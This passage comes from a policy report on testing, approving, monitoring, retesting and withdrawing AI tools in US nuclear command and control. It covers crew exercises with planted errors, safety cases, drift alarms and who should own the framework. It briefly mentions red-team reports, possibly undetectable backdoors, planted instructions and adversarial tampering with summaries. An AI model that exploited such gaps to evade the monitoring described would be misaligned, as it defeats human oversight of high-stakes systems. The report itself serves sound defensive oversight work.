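| Carrying on without the AI | The officer still briefs on time after the model stops | At least 45 of 50 runs |

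The mark is 188 out of 200 errors because catching that many shows with 95% confidence that the officers' true rate is at least 90%, provided that the runs are independent. If they caught only 180, their true rate could easily be below 90%. There is also a mark for rejected pages because an officer who distrusted every summary would catch all the errors but make the model useless.

### How many crews it would take

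The number of crews needed depends on how large a difference the exercise has to detect. Suppose crews without the model make the wrong judgement in 10% of runs. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, 23% of participants changed their answers. If a flawed summary misled the same share of the crews who would otherwise have been right, the error rate would rise to about 31%. If trained crews were half as likely to be misled, it would rise to about 20%.

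A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of wrong judgements. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Wrong without the model | Wrong with a flawed summary | Runs in each group | Crews, at four runs each |
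|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 55 | 14 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 | 50 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 | 171 |

Fifty crews is a sensible target, but it would require 150 people. The warning centre in the example has 40 analysts, enough for 13 crews at most, and an exercise of that size could reliably detect only a very large effect. The exercise would therefore need staff from other sites or people who recently left the job. These figures are also based on the assumption that each run is independent. Differences in general skill largely cancel out because every crew works both with and without the model, but the exercise would need more crews if some trust the model much more than others.

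Proving that the model helps would be much harder. If accurate summaries cut wrong judgements from 10% to 6%, a test would need about 180 crews to confirm it.

The framework should set a separate pass mark for crews' performance with flawed summaries, so that good results with accurate ones can't offset a failure. Supporters of the model could reasonably argue that average performance matters more. If crews are wrong in 6% of runs with accurate summaries, 20% with flawed ones and 10% without the model, the model lowers the average error rate unless more than about 29% of its summaries are flawed. Component tests might show that fewer than 1 in 100 are. But those tests are least reliable for a full-scale attack, and an adversary who could tamper with the reports would choose when the errors appeared.

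### How STRATCOM tests nuclear weapon systems now

STRATCOM already has a procedure for testing crews and equipment together. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction, which dates from June 2020 and which Hayes's research group, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Under SI 526-01, flight tests should, if feasible, begin with an exercise version of the launch order and end with the weapon's release. The armed services then estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and complete every step in time, including decoding and authenticating the order and unlocking the weapon.

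The Air Force also simulates launches of land-based missiles twice a year. Crews turn their keys, but the missile stays in its silo. STRATCOM grades the radio link from its airborne command post to the silos by colour. A connection rate of 99% is green, and anything below 96% is red.

Several of these rules would suit an AI exercise. Testers have to log every result and explain each failure and exclusion in enough detail for a reader to recalculate the totals. A service that can't run enough tests has to request a waiver in writing, stating the added risk, how it will reduce that risk, and the smallest decline the reduced testing could detect.

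The instruction also distinguishes initial tests, which estimate reliability to a set precision, from annual tests, which check whether reliability has declined. In the summary exercise, detecting a fall from 94% to 84% between two years in the share of planted errors caught would take about 150 flawed pages each year, or 38 crews.

Other parts don't carry over. The tests begin when someone sends an order, so they leave out the warning and the decision, where the launch classifier and the summary model would be used. They measure whether crews can act on a valid order, and a crew that perfectly carried out an order based on a false alarm would therefore pass.

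STRATCOM wants the weapons it tests to be, over the long term, a random sample of the deployed force, because one missile may have a fault that another lacks. But copies of an AI model are identical, so testing 50 copies on one scenario reveals no more about the model than testing one. Testers have to sample situations and crews instead.

Hayes notes that the instruction has no measures for AI errors, adversarial inputs or the timing of work between people and AI, though STRATCOM may have revised it since 2020. He also criticises how it uses its existing measures, because it leaves crew performance out of the figure for weapon reliability. A missile that works 90% of the time would keep that rating even if its crew received and carried out an order only 85% of the time, although missile and crew together would succeed in only 76.5% of cases. An AI assessment would make the same mistake if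 it reported a classifier's accuracy without the performance of the analysts who use it.

### What an exercise can't reproduce

Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued that nobody could give a single meaningful probability that nuclear communications would work in a war. Satellites, aircraft and power supplies would fail at different times, some links might be restored, and operators would improvise. Peacetime tests can't fully include that improvisation without weakening the procedures that stop unauthorised launches.

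The summary exercise has the same limitation. Its crews know that no missiles are coming and that half the summaries could be flawed, even if nobody has told them the proportion. In service, an officer might read accurate pages for months before seeing a bad one, and would probably be less alert by then. Real fear could make people check more carefully or stop them thinking clearly, and an exercise can't show which.

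Testers cannot run surprise simulations in a working warning centre. They can hide the timing of the planted errors and include some crews who have worked with the model for months, but the share of errors caught will probably still be higher than in real operation.

Judgement is also hard to rehearse. In Scharre's account of the 1983 Soviet alarm, Petrov doubted the warning because a surprise American attack should have involved far more than five missiles, and because he knew the satellite system was new. An exercise can test this kind of judgement only if its designers think to include a small attack or an unreliable sensor.

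Even a perfect result would not show that crews are reliable enough. If none of the 600 main runs ended in a wrong judgement, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that crews go wrong less than 1 time in 200 in conditions like those of the exercise. The earlier calculation for the launch classifier required that people let a double false alarm lead to a launch no more than 1 time in 100,000. This gap supports Shanahan's view that exercises and wargames are "crucial, yet insufficient". An exercise can provide strong grounds for rejecting a tool, but officials who approve a tool that passes would still be relying partly on judgement.

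## Approving, monitoring, retesting and withdrawing a system

The official deciding whether to approve the launch classifier now has test results for the model, a red team's report and records of trials with crews. A safety case combines such evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

### A safety case for the launch classifier

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The arguments are easy to leave out. For example, the classifier's 30,000 clean trials support a claim about next year's false alarms only if next year's harmless events resemble the recorded ones. Reviewers can't challenge that assumption unless it is written down.

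The main claim might be that 40 analysts can use the classifier to sort infrared events without unacceptable risk, as long as no more than one of the current satellites is out of service. This claim depends on several narrower ones, shown here with invented results.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rarely reports a harmless event as a launch | Future events will resemble recorded ones | No false alarms in 30,000 recorded events | A new kind of reflection |
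| It rarely misses a launch | Simulated launches resemble real ones | No misses in 6,000 trials across 20 combinations of missile and viewing condition | The simulators may share a wrong assumption about a foreign missile |
| Analysts catch most of its errors | They can see the raw readings and have two minutes | Crews caught 188 of 200 planted errors | Crews knew that it was an exercise |
| Nobody has tampered with it | A cleared team trained it on data it had checked | Red team report; digital fingerprint of the file | Some backdoors are undetectable |
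| The centre can work without it | The fixed-rule software runs on separate hardware | Crews succeeded in 47 of 50 drills | Skills may fade |

The claim about missed launches has the weakest support. An official could still reasonably approve the classifier if the older fixed-rule software keeps raising its own alarms, because a mistake by the classifier would not then silence them. But that argument also depends on the older software's error rates. Lee and colleagues note that developers often judge an AI by comparing it with an existing system that nobody formally certified. Testers should therefore run both programs on the same events.

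The people who write a safety case usually want the tool approved. A framework should include funding for a second security-cleared team to write the case against approval, and the approving official should answer that team's objections in writing before signing.

### Approval gates

Kapusta and colleagues divide their assurance process for military AI into three phases. Developers first describe the need and the system, write the claims, and set out how reviewers will judge the assurance case. They then test, fix problems, check the fixes and add the results to the case, repeating this until stakeholders accept the main claim. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service. Acceptance holds only while the system stays within its scope, works well and keeps its risks acceptable.

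Review and acceptance are separate steps. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, and whoever accepts the case takes on the remaining risk. Kapusta and colleagues want one case to cover safety, security and performance together, because specialists who work separately can each approve a system and miss a problem that spans their fields. For the classifier, a cybersecurity team might approve the network and testers might approve the accuracy, but neither might ask whether an adversary could fool the satellite with a heat source on the ground.

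The framework by Kapusta and colleagues does not specify who accepts the risk or how much is acceptable, and it lets developers set the approval procedure. This gives developers too much freedom for NC3. Whichever office signs, the approving official should be outside the programme that bought the tool, senior enough to answer for a false warning that reaches the President, and free to refuse. Kapusta and colleagues also include "risks related to the understanding of risks" among those to be weighed. The official would therefore accept in writing both the measured false alarm rate and the fact that nobody knows how the classifier would perform in a full-scale attack.

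### Running beside the old system

Approval can be given in stages. A cautious official would first run the classifier on live satellite data received through a one-way link. Its output would go to a log that the analysts on duty cannot see, so that it doesn't influence them at this stage.

In the earlier example, the sensors register 10,000 harmless events and about 200 launches a year. An 18-month trial would cover 15,000 harmless events and 300 launches. If the classifier made no mistakes, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put its miss rate for routine launches below 1 in 100. The 15,000 new harmless events, added to the 30,000 earlier trials, would lower the upper bound on its false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000. The trial would also reveal faults that a test on stored recordings can miss, such as a delayed data feed.

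A silent trial is less useful for the summary model, because serious warning conferences are rare. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, an 18-month trial would include only four or five threat assessment conferences.

In the next stage, limited use, the classifier could draw analysts' attention to an event but not dismiss one, so it could not remove an alarm that the fixed-rule software had raised. Analysts might still relax when the classifier flagged nothing, so testers should compare their work before and after it is introduced. The classifier would probably be most useful for dismissing harmless events, but this is also the most dangerous thing to let it do, so that permission should come last. Each permission should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, unless the official renews it, so that a trial does not become permanent by default.

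### Logs, drift alarms and near misses

Once analysts are using the classifier, the log should record the sensor data, the model's version and output, what the display showed, and what the analyst did. The contractor should not be able to edit the log.

Counting false alarms is a slow way to notice that the classifier is getting worse. If it raises one a year on average, two or more will occur in about one year in four even when nothing has changed. The number of events it marks "unsure" is a faster signal. In the earlier example, it marks 2% of harmless events "unsure", or about 17 a month. A drift alarm set at 30 a month would go off by chance about once in 40 years. If the share of unsure answers doubled, the alarm would go off in the first month about three times in four. These figures assume that events are independent. Odd weather can cause many at once, so the real threshold might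 have to be higher.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI that predicts how its surroundings will change, notes that a mismatch between prediction and reality can come from the model, the environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and that the mismatch alone does not show which. It recommends linking every warning signal to a response chosen in advance. When the classifier's drift alarm sounds, engineers could replay old recordings through it. If the answers match the original ones, the model is probably intact, and the engineers should check the satellites and what they are observing.

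A sudden burst of unfamiliar signals needs a different response, because a real attack would look like that. An automatic shutdown would remove the classifier just as an attack began, and an adversary might learn to trigger the shutdown. The display should switch to the fixed-rule software, as the approval already requires outside tested conditions. But any alarm the classifier has raised should stay on the screen until a person clears it.

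Near misses provide much more data than failures. If analysts catch 94% of the classifier's errors, there will be about 16 near misses for every error that gets past them. But analysts may not report an error they caught, because it seemed trivial or they like the tool. The software should therefore log every disagreement between the classifier, the fixed-rule program and the analyst's final label. NC3 needs this record whether or not Congress creates the incident repository that the Senate committee proposed.

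### Which changes force which tests

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI that acts physically, says that an approval "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists new users, new tasks and recalibrated sensors, as well as retraining, among the changes that matter. It proposes targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation of the whole system after major ones.

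Deciding which changes are minor is the hard part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if it preserves the component's interface contract, which sets out what the rest of the system can rely on the component to accept and deliver. That works for ordinary code, but a retrained classifier could take the same data and give the same kinds of label while making completely different mistakes. Its contract would therefore have to include its error rates, and checking those means running the component test again.

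A rule for the classifier might look like this:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the surrounding software | Speed, display, data feed | Replay all 30,000 recordings and check that every answer is the same |
| New satellite or recalibrated sensor | Both error rates | Component tests on data from that sensor, then a silent trial |
| Retrained model | Error rates, security, analysts' ability to catch errors | All component and security tests, a silent trial, and a new crew trial |
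| New display or fewer analysts | Whether analysts catch errors | A new crew trial |
| Adversary deploys a new missile | Miss rate | Tests on simulations of that missile |
| Attackers get much better tools | Security | A new red team exercise |
| New use | The whole case | A new inventory entry and a new approval |

The last three rows involve no change to the software, so a rule that depended on version numbers would miss them.

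*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a way to keep this work manageable. When something changes, engineers reopen only the affected claims, which already include estimates of the effort needed to produce new evidence. Software can redo the checks that take little effort, and people review the claims with the highest stakes. If a new satellite were added, engineers would reopen the claims about the classifier's false alarms and missed launches, but probably not the claim that the centre can work without the classifier.

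### When the supplier updates faster than anyone can test

Suppose the company behind the summary model releases a new version every four months, while a full test takes a year, mainly because of the exercise with crews. By the time testers finish testing one version, the company will have released three more. If each release restarted the test, no version would complete it.

The Pentagon could freeze the version it has approved and put one newer version through the full test every two years. The model in use would always be between one and three years old. Its known flaws would remain, and an adversary would have longer to study it. The Pentagon would also need the supplier's agreement, because Lee and colleagues note that companies may change their models without notice. The contract should provide a fixed copy that the company cannot alter remotely. Engineers would still have to patch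 the network and software around the model.

Partial retesting is quicker. Experts could grade 300 new pages in about 150 hours and repeat the tests for omissions and planted instructions. But even benign updates can have severe unintended effects, such as the loss of earlier abilities, according to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). Without the crew exercise, testers would also not know how officers handle the new model's mistakes. Suppose the old version makes a serious error on 1 page in 100 and officers catch 94% of them, so 6 flawed pages in every 10,000 get through. The new version makes half as many errors, but they are more plausible and officers catch only 80% of them. Then 10 flawed pages in every 10,000 get through, and the update has made the conference less safe.

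Small losses can also add up. If every update makes the summaries slightly worse and testers compare each version only with the one before, six updates in two years could cause a large decline without any version failing a test. Testers should instead compare each version with the last one that passed the full test.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* proposes a mathematical alternative. Engineers calculate a range of weights within which the model is guaranteed to meet a given specification, then keep every update inside that range. This might suit the classifier, which a government team can itself retrain. But the guarantee covers only the specification, so it could not ensure that the classifier recognises a new missile.

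The Pentagon could also refuse the update, and remove the tool if the old version is no longer safe to run. It would lose little by doing this with the summary model. Doing it with a program that detects intruders on NC3 networks could be dangerous, since an old version may not recognise the latest attacks. Partial retesting makes more sense for that program.

Freezing the model looks best for any system that feeds the warning assessment, because the summary model's approval depends on how well officers know its mistakes. The main objection is that the Pentagon would fall behind. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the leading AI company changes every month or even every week. That is a good reason to update office tools often,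 but a newer summary model may be worse in the respect that matters.

### Taking a system out of service

Anyone in charge of a shift should be able to suspend the classifier at once, but only the official who approved it should be able to restore it. Suspension costs little while the fixed-rule software is running, so the triggers can be strict:

- the classifier misses a real launch of a type it has passed tests on
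- the file's digital fingerprint doesn't match the approved version
- someone may have stolen the model's weights
- the approval expires
- crews fail a drill without the classifier

Removing a system permanently takes much longer. In March 2026, after the dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove all products of the AI company Anthropic. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Officials had to prioritise these critical systems, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The order does not prove that an Anthropic model was running in NC3, but a source told CBS News that the military mainly used the company's model, Claude, to sift and summarise intelligence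 reports, which is close to the summary model's job.

The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but by July the Pentagon had already moved its target to the end of September (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in late September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to a Korean summary of that report (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026), the delay arose because Claude was part of several systems.

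Removing Claude took about seven months, even though senior leaders wanted it removed. Claude had not failed, so staff could keep using it while they arranged a replacement. After a dangerous failure in a warning centre, staff would have to stop using the system immediately. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake. A backup model would help in NC3 only if it had already passed the same year of tests, and two language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

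The Pentagon's chief information officer could exempt critical work from the ban if it had "no viable alternative" and the office concerned submitted a plan to reduce the risk. An NC3 framework should rule out approval of any tool that the centre cannot do without, so that there is always a viable alternative.

A fallback can become unusable even if nobody removes it. If analysts serve for three years, none of those on duty four years after the classifier arrives will have worked without it. Managers may also cut the staff from 40 analysts to 25 because the classifier has reduced the workload. The fixed-rule software would still be running, but too few analysts would be left to check the extra events it flags.

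Every crew should therefore work one ordinary shift a month without the classifier. The classifier could keep running silently, with a second team watching its output in case the crew missed something. If crews get slower or make more mistakes than they did when the official approved the classifier, they should get more practice, and its use should be limited until they recover. Staff cuts that would leave too few people for the fallback should void the approval.

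### Fail-safe reviews

Each approval covers only one tool, so nobody may notice the total risk. If 20 tools each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious false warning, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes such a warning in a given year is about 1 in 50. A good place to add up these risks is a fail-safe review, which is a periodic independent look at how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Reviewers can also find a supplier or data set that several tools share.

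The United States has held two such reviews of its nuclear systems. In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead a committee on safeguards in nuclear command and control. It produced more than 50 steps in 1992, according to Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack warning system. Its aims included preventing nuclear use because of a false warning, according to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigned for the review. The review is therefore broader than the surety rules.

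Very little about the second review is public. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that it ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI offers the Kirkpatrick committee's final report for download, but for the later review it offers only the section of law that ordered it. It is therefore unclear what the reviewers concluded about AI, or whether the Pentagon has acted on their advice. Such secrecy is common. In June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general finished an evaluation of whether the department could keep control of nuclear forces after a nuclear attack, but released only the title and a notice that no redacted version exists (DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025)).

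In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new safety reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that people can test a technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert and time for them to learn from each other.

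The two American reviews ended 32 years apart. A supplier that updates its model every four months would release 96 versions in that time, so a review every two or three years would be more useful. The next review has no obvious trigger. The Biden administration committed to the last one in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but the Pentagon is now conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full posture review (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Congress could write a regular schedule into law. It could also require a short public summary with three figures that would be of little help to an adversary: the number of AI tools the reviewers examined, the number they wanted suspended, and the share of their recommendations that the Pentagon had carried out.

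Other nuclear states can hold their own reviews without a treaty or inspections, so these reviews are easier to arrange than a moratorium. NTI has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A private review can find a fault that might have led to a launch against a rival, although it gives the rival no proof that the system is safe.

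## Who writes, runs and maintains the framework

The FAS memo on risk assessment is the most specific public proposal for dividing up this work. A policy fellow wrote it during a part-time, six-month programme, so it has no official weight. But it names offices, so readers can check whether those offices could do the job.

### The FAS proposal

Five bodies would write the framework together. The Pentagon's nuclear deterrence policy office would take part because it oversees nuclear modernisation and coordinates with other agencies. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy would make sure the framework fits wider defence policy and international commitments. STRATCOM would contribute its operational knowledge of NC3, DARPA its experience of attacking AI models, and the NNSA its work on nuclear safety and simulation. CDAO and STRATCOM would then apply the framework, with DARPA and the NNSA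 as technical advisers. DARPA and CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Pentagon and the Department of Energy jointly manage the nuclear arsenal.

The memo also covers AI for maintaining warheads, which explains why the NNSA has such a large role. For NC3 alone, the plan has gaps. Nobody is in charge of the five authors, and no official is assigned to approve tools or check the approvals. NORAD has no role, although its commander judges whether an attack is in progress. STRATCOM would help write the rules, apply them and then depend on the tools that passed.

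Congress made the nuclear deterrence office the Pentagon's central policy lead on nuclear weapons in 2024, and a year later told the Pentagon to give it the authority and resources to oversee related acquisition programmes, according to Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026). The office's head, Robert Kadlec, had worked mainly in health and biosecurity, so he would probably rely on others for expertise in both AI and NC3. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also supervises DARPA. It is unconfirmed whether either office's duties changed in 2026.

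A House bill would authorise $32.76 billion for the NNSA in fiscal year 2027 (Exchange Monitor, 2026), compared with nearly $26 billion for 2026 (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 47*). But the agency's main job is maintaining warheads, so a larger total doesn't guarantee any money for testing AI in NC3.

### Two councils with a claim to NC3

The six members of the Nuclear Weapons Council are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM's commander, the head of the NNSA, and the Pentagon's under secretaries for acquisition, research and policy. In January 2013, Congress added oversight of NC3 to the council's legal duties, then removed it that December, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council*.

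The December act also created a separate body for this purpose. The U.S. Code's *Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System* lists its members, four of whom also sit on the Nuclear Weapons Council. The others are the director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the head of the White House Military Office.

Seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council would therefore give DARPA and CDAO a say over warheads and missiles, but perhaps not over the launch classifier. The seats would also add less than the memo suggests, because the under secretary who supervises both offices is already a member. AI expertise would be more useful on the NC3 oversight council, because no research official has a guaranteed seat there. The Secretary of Defense can appoint other Pentagon officers to that council, so CDAO could join without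 a new law.

The FY2026 act makes the boundary less clear. Congress called the Nuclear Weapons Council "the primary mechanism" for coordinating nuclear deterrence work in both departments. Liang reports that the council can now review the armed services' plans and budgets each year, whereas before it reviewed only the NNSA's. Since the services buy many NC3 systems, both councils could claim authority over AI in those systems, or each could leave it to the other.

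Congress has set a precedent for bringing advisers into the Nuclear Weapons Council without making them members. In 2019 it required four budget officials or their deputies to attend the council's meetings, but let the chairman exclude them case by case to protect classified information. The same exception could be a serious problem for AI advisers, because the chairman might exclude them from discussions of the most secret systems.

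Even the right council would be a poor owner, because the Vice Chairman would have very little time for the framework. He sits on both councils, co-chairs the steering committee on advanced AI and helps to approve autonomous weapons. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed replacing a similar council for GPS and other navigation systems with one accountable official. It complained of a "lack of clear direction and sense of urgency", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. If that official could not certify that a service had budgeted for its navigation equipment, the head of the service would lose a tenth of the travel budget. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal survived the negotiations over the final act. One committee's view of navigation is limited evidence about NC3, but it supports putting a single official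 in charge of the framework.

### Five possible owners

The ratings below are rough judgements. Those for AI skill and clearances are the least certain, because these offices publish little about their staff.

| Possible owner | Authority over NC3 tools | Independence from the operator | AI skill | Clearances | Money that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATCOM's NC3 organisation | Strong in operations | None | Limited | Full | Steady, but operations compete for it |
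| DOT&E | Can report a failure but not block a tool | Strong | Limited | Good | In doubt |
| Section 1533 team | Writes the general method | Fair | Strong | Uneven | Ends in December 2030 |
| NNSA and its laboratories | None | Strong | Strong | Full for warheads | Growing, mostly for other work |
| Independent commission | Can only recommend | Strongest | Depends on its members | Slow to obtain | Ends with the commission |

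STRATCOM has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a Pentagon review in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and it has an NC3 Enterprise Center for this work. But its authority is limited because the 40 analysts who use the launch classifier work for NORAD's commander, and intelligence agencies own some of the tools whose output the analysts receive.

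DOT&E's independence would be much less useful after the two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported. Suppose 20 high-risk tools each need a full test every two years, and DOT&E's present budget covers exactly those ten tests a year. If its capacity fell in proportion to its budget, it could run about three tests a year, and each tool would wait about six years between tests.

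The section 1533 team, which is writing the Pentagon's general method for assessing AI, has the best mix of technical offices. CDAO leads it, and Basumallik and colleagues report that the chief AI officers of the military's combatant commands are also members. STRATCOM, the operator, is one of those commands, so the team is only partly independent of it. The Pentagon has to name leads for specialised subject areas by 1 January 2027, and naming one for NC3 would be an easy first step. But the team closes on 31 December 2030, and some of the tools it assessed could stay in use for decades after that.

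The NNSA's laboratories don't operate NC3, and Sandia's engineers showed with warhead locks that people outside the armed services can make a safety standard stricter. According to the FAS memo, the NNSA also leads some of the government's tests of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The laboratories would make good testers but could not order STRATCOM to stop using anything. They are also under pressure to move faster. The FY2026 act gave the NNSA a programme to produce new or modified weapons within five years, using "tailored risk-acceptance processes".

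An independent commission on AI in NC3 could recruit AI researchers whom the Pentagon can't hire, if they got clearances in time. Its advice would not bind anyone, but Congress could give it some force by making certain spending conditional on the Pentagon starting annual briefings about the commission's recommendations. Liang reports that the FY2026 act does this for a 2023 commission on nuclear posture.

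Whoever owns the framework will struggle to find people who understand both AI and nuclear command and control. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers were too unfamiliar with AI to identify ways of evaluating AI systems. In *Two Black Boxes* (September 2026), Murphy stressed the need for shared knowledge after a training programme took national security professionals to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week. Such visits help officials ask better questions, but reviewing a safety case requires permanent staff.

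### Inside the command or outside it

STRATCOM's best argument for owning the framework is that it knows the system. Its staff can tell which documented fallbacks don't exist in practice, how long an officer actually has to check a page, and what else stops working when a tool fails. Outsiders would learn these things late, perhaps only after an accident. The command can also act at once when something goes wrong, and it already runs a demanding test programme for nuclear weapons. Crews are more likely to follow rules that their own command helped to write.

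The argument for an outside owner is that people who run a system every day get used to its faults. Before June 1980, nobody kept a list of the equipment faults that had sent false warning data. Hayes found that the weapon reliability figure in STRATCOM's current tests leaves out crew performance. Neither case suggests bad faith. But Admiral Correll has publicly promoted AI, and an officer on his staff would need some courage to fail a tool the admiral had asked for.

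Civil nuclear power had a similar conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until a 1974 act of Congress split it up and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Separating promotion from regulation is harder for NC3 than for power stations, because a regulator can visit a reactor for years and learn how it works, while very few outsiders can ever see a warning centre at work.

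STRATCOM's knowledge is most useful for writing requirements and running the tools, while independence matters most for testing and approval. A single owner would lack one or the other, so it is better to divide the work.

| Task | Who leads | Who helps | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the framework | Assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence | STRATCOM, NORAD, CDAO, DARPA, NNSA | One person signs the text and answers for it |
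| Tests the tools | DOT&E | CDAO tests models; DARPA and the NNSA's laboratories attack them; STRATCOM and NORAD provide crews | The contractor and the buyer set no pass marks |
| Approves high-risk uses | Deputy Secretary of Defense | A second cleared team argues against approval | No delegation; written reasons |
| Approves other uses | STRATCOM's commander | CDAO | Auditors can challenge the risk level |
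| Audits the whole process | A standing independent panel | GAO | The panel reports to Congress |
| Updates the framework | A permanent NC3 lead in CDAO | The NNSA's laboratories | Fixed dates and forced early revisions |

The assistant secretary is a reasonable lead author because the office already coordinates nuclear policy, but its new role overseeing acquisition makes it a poor choice to approve tools. The Deputy Secretary is senior enough to refuse a tool that STRATCOM wants. With 20 high-risk tools and approvals that last two years, the Deputy Secretary would make about ten decisions a year.

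The weak point of this arrangement is that the Deputy Secretary must also carry out the Pentagon's strategy of adopting AI quickly, so the auditors should report to Congress. The panel could also conduct the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants in every nuclear state. If Congress accepts the cut to DOT&E, the NNSA's laboratories should lead the tests instead, with their own budget line.

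### When to revise it

The Pentagon could time its revisions of the framework to an assessment that US law already requires. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* requires the responsible officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear command and control system in every even-numbered year, and to report by 1 December to the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council. The Pentagon could issue the first edition of the framework in June 2027, when its general method for assessing AI is due. It could then use the December 2028 assessment to prepare a second edition for June 2029, and issue a new edition every two years after that.

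The December 2030 assessment is due only 30 days before the section 1533 team closes, so the Pentagon should move the team's NC3 work to a permanent office well before then.

The House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon report on its plan for modernising nuclear weapons and their command system every four years instead of every two. A four-year cycle may suit plans for missiles and bombers, which change slowly, but a supplier that releases a new AI model every four months would produce 12 versions in that time. AI's ability to break into networks can also improve sharply within months.

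Even two years is too long after some events. These should force an early revision:

- a false warning involving an approved tool reaches a threat assessment conference
- a tool that passed every test fails in a way that none of the tests covered
- AI defeats a type of defence that the security tests treated as sound
- someone proposes a new kind of AI for NC3, such as an agent that can act on its own
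- the President changes when or how the country might use nuclear weapons

The lead author could have 30 days to issue temporary instructions and 180 days to publish a revised text. Approvals granted under the old edition should stay valid unless the temporary instructions name them. Otherwise, every revision would restart a year of testing for every tool, and officials would soon avoid revisions.

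A change in nuclear strategy may come with some notice. The President must send Congress a report 60 days before changing the strategy after a nuclear posture review. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, the Pentagon's current review is narrower, so the House committee proposed extending the rule to "similar" evaluations. If that became law, the people who write the framework would have two months to work out which approvals assumed the old strategy.

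### What Congress sees

Congress has already asked for some of this information. The House Armed Services Committee requested a report by 31 December 2025 on plans for using AI in nuclear command and control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The request was in the text that accompanied the bill, not in the law, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon delivered the report. The NC3 oversight council had to report to Congress every year until 2021, according to the U.S. Code.

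Individual members of Congress can sometimes get further. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing within 60 days on its steering committee for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues think steady interest from even one or a few members could keep the committee a high priority for the Pentagon. But such interest can disappear after an election, so the law should require reporting on NC3.

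The law could require a classified annual report to the defence committees, covering every high-risk use, every waiver, every refusal and the number of near misses. If the Pentagon had approved 20 tools and refused none, members would have good reason to ask whether the tests were too easy. The Pentagon should also tell Congress within 30 days of suspending a high-risk tool or starting an early revision. Congress already requires briefings within 30 days of milestones in the section 1533 team's work.

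Members would still depend on the Pentagon's own summary of events, so GAO's cleared auditors should have access to the original logs, including entries where operators disagreed with a tool's output but nobody reported a near miss.

### What allies and rivals see

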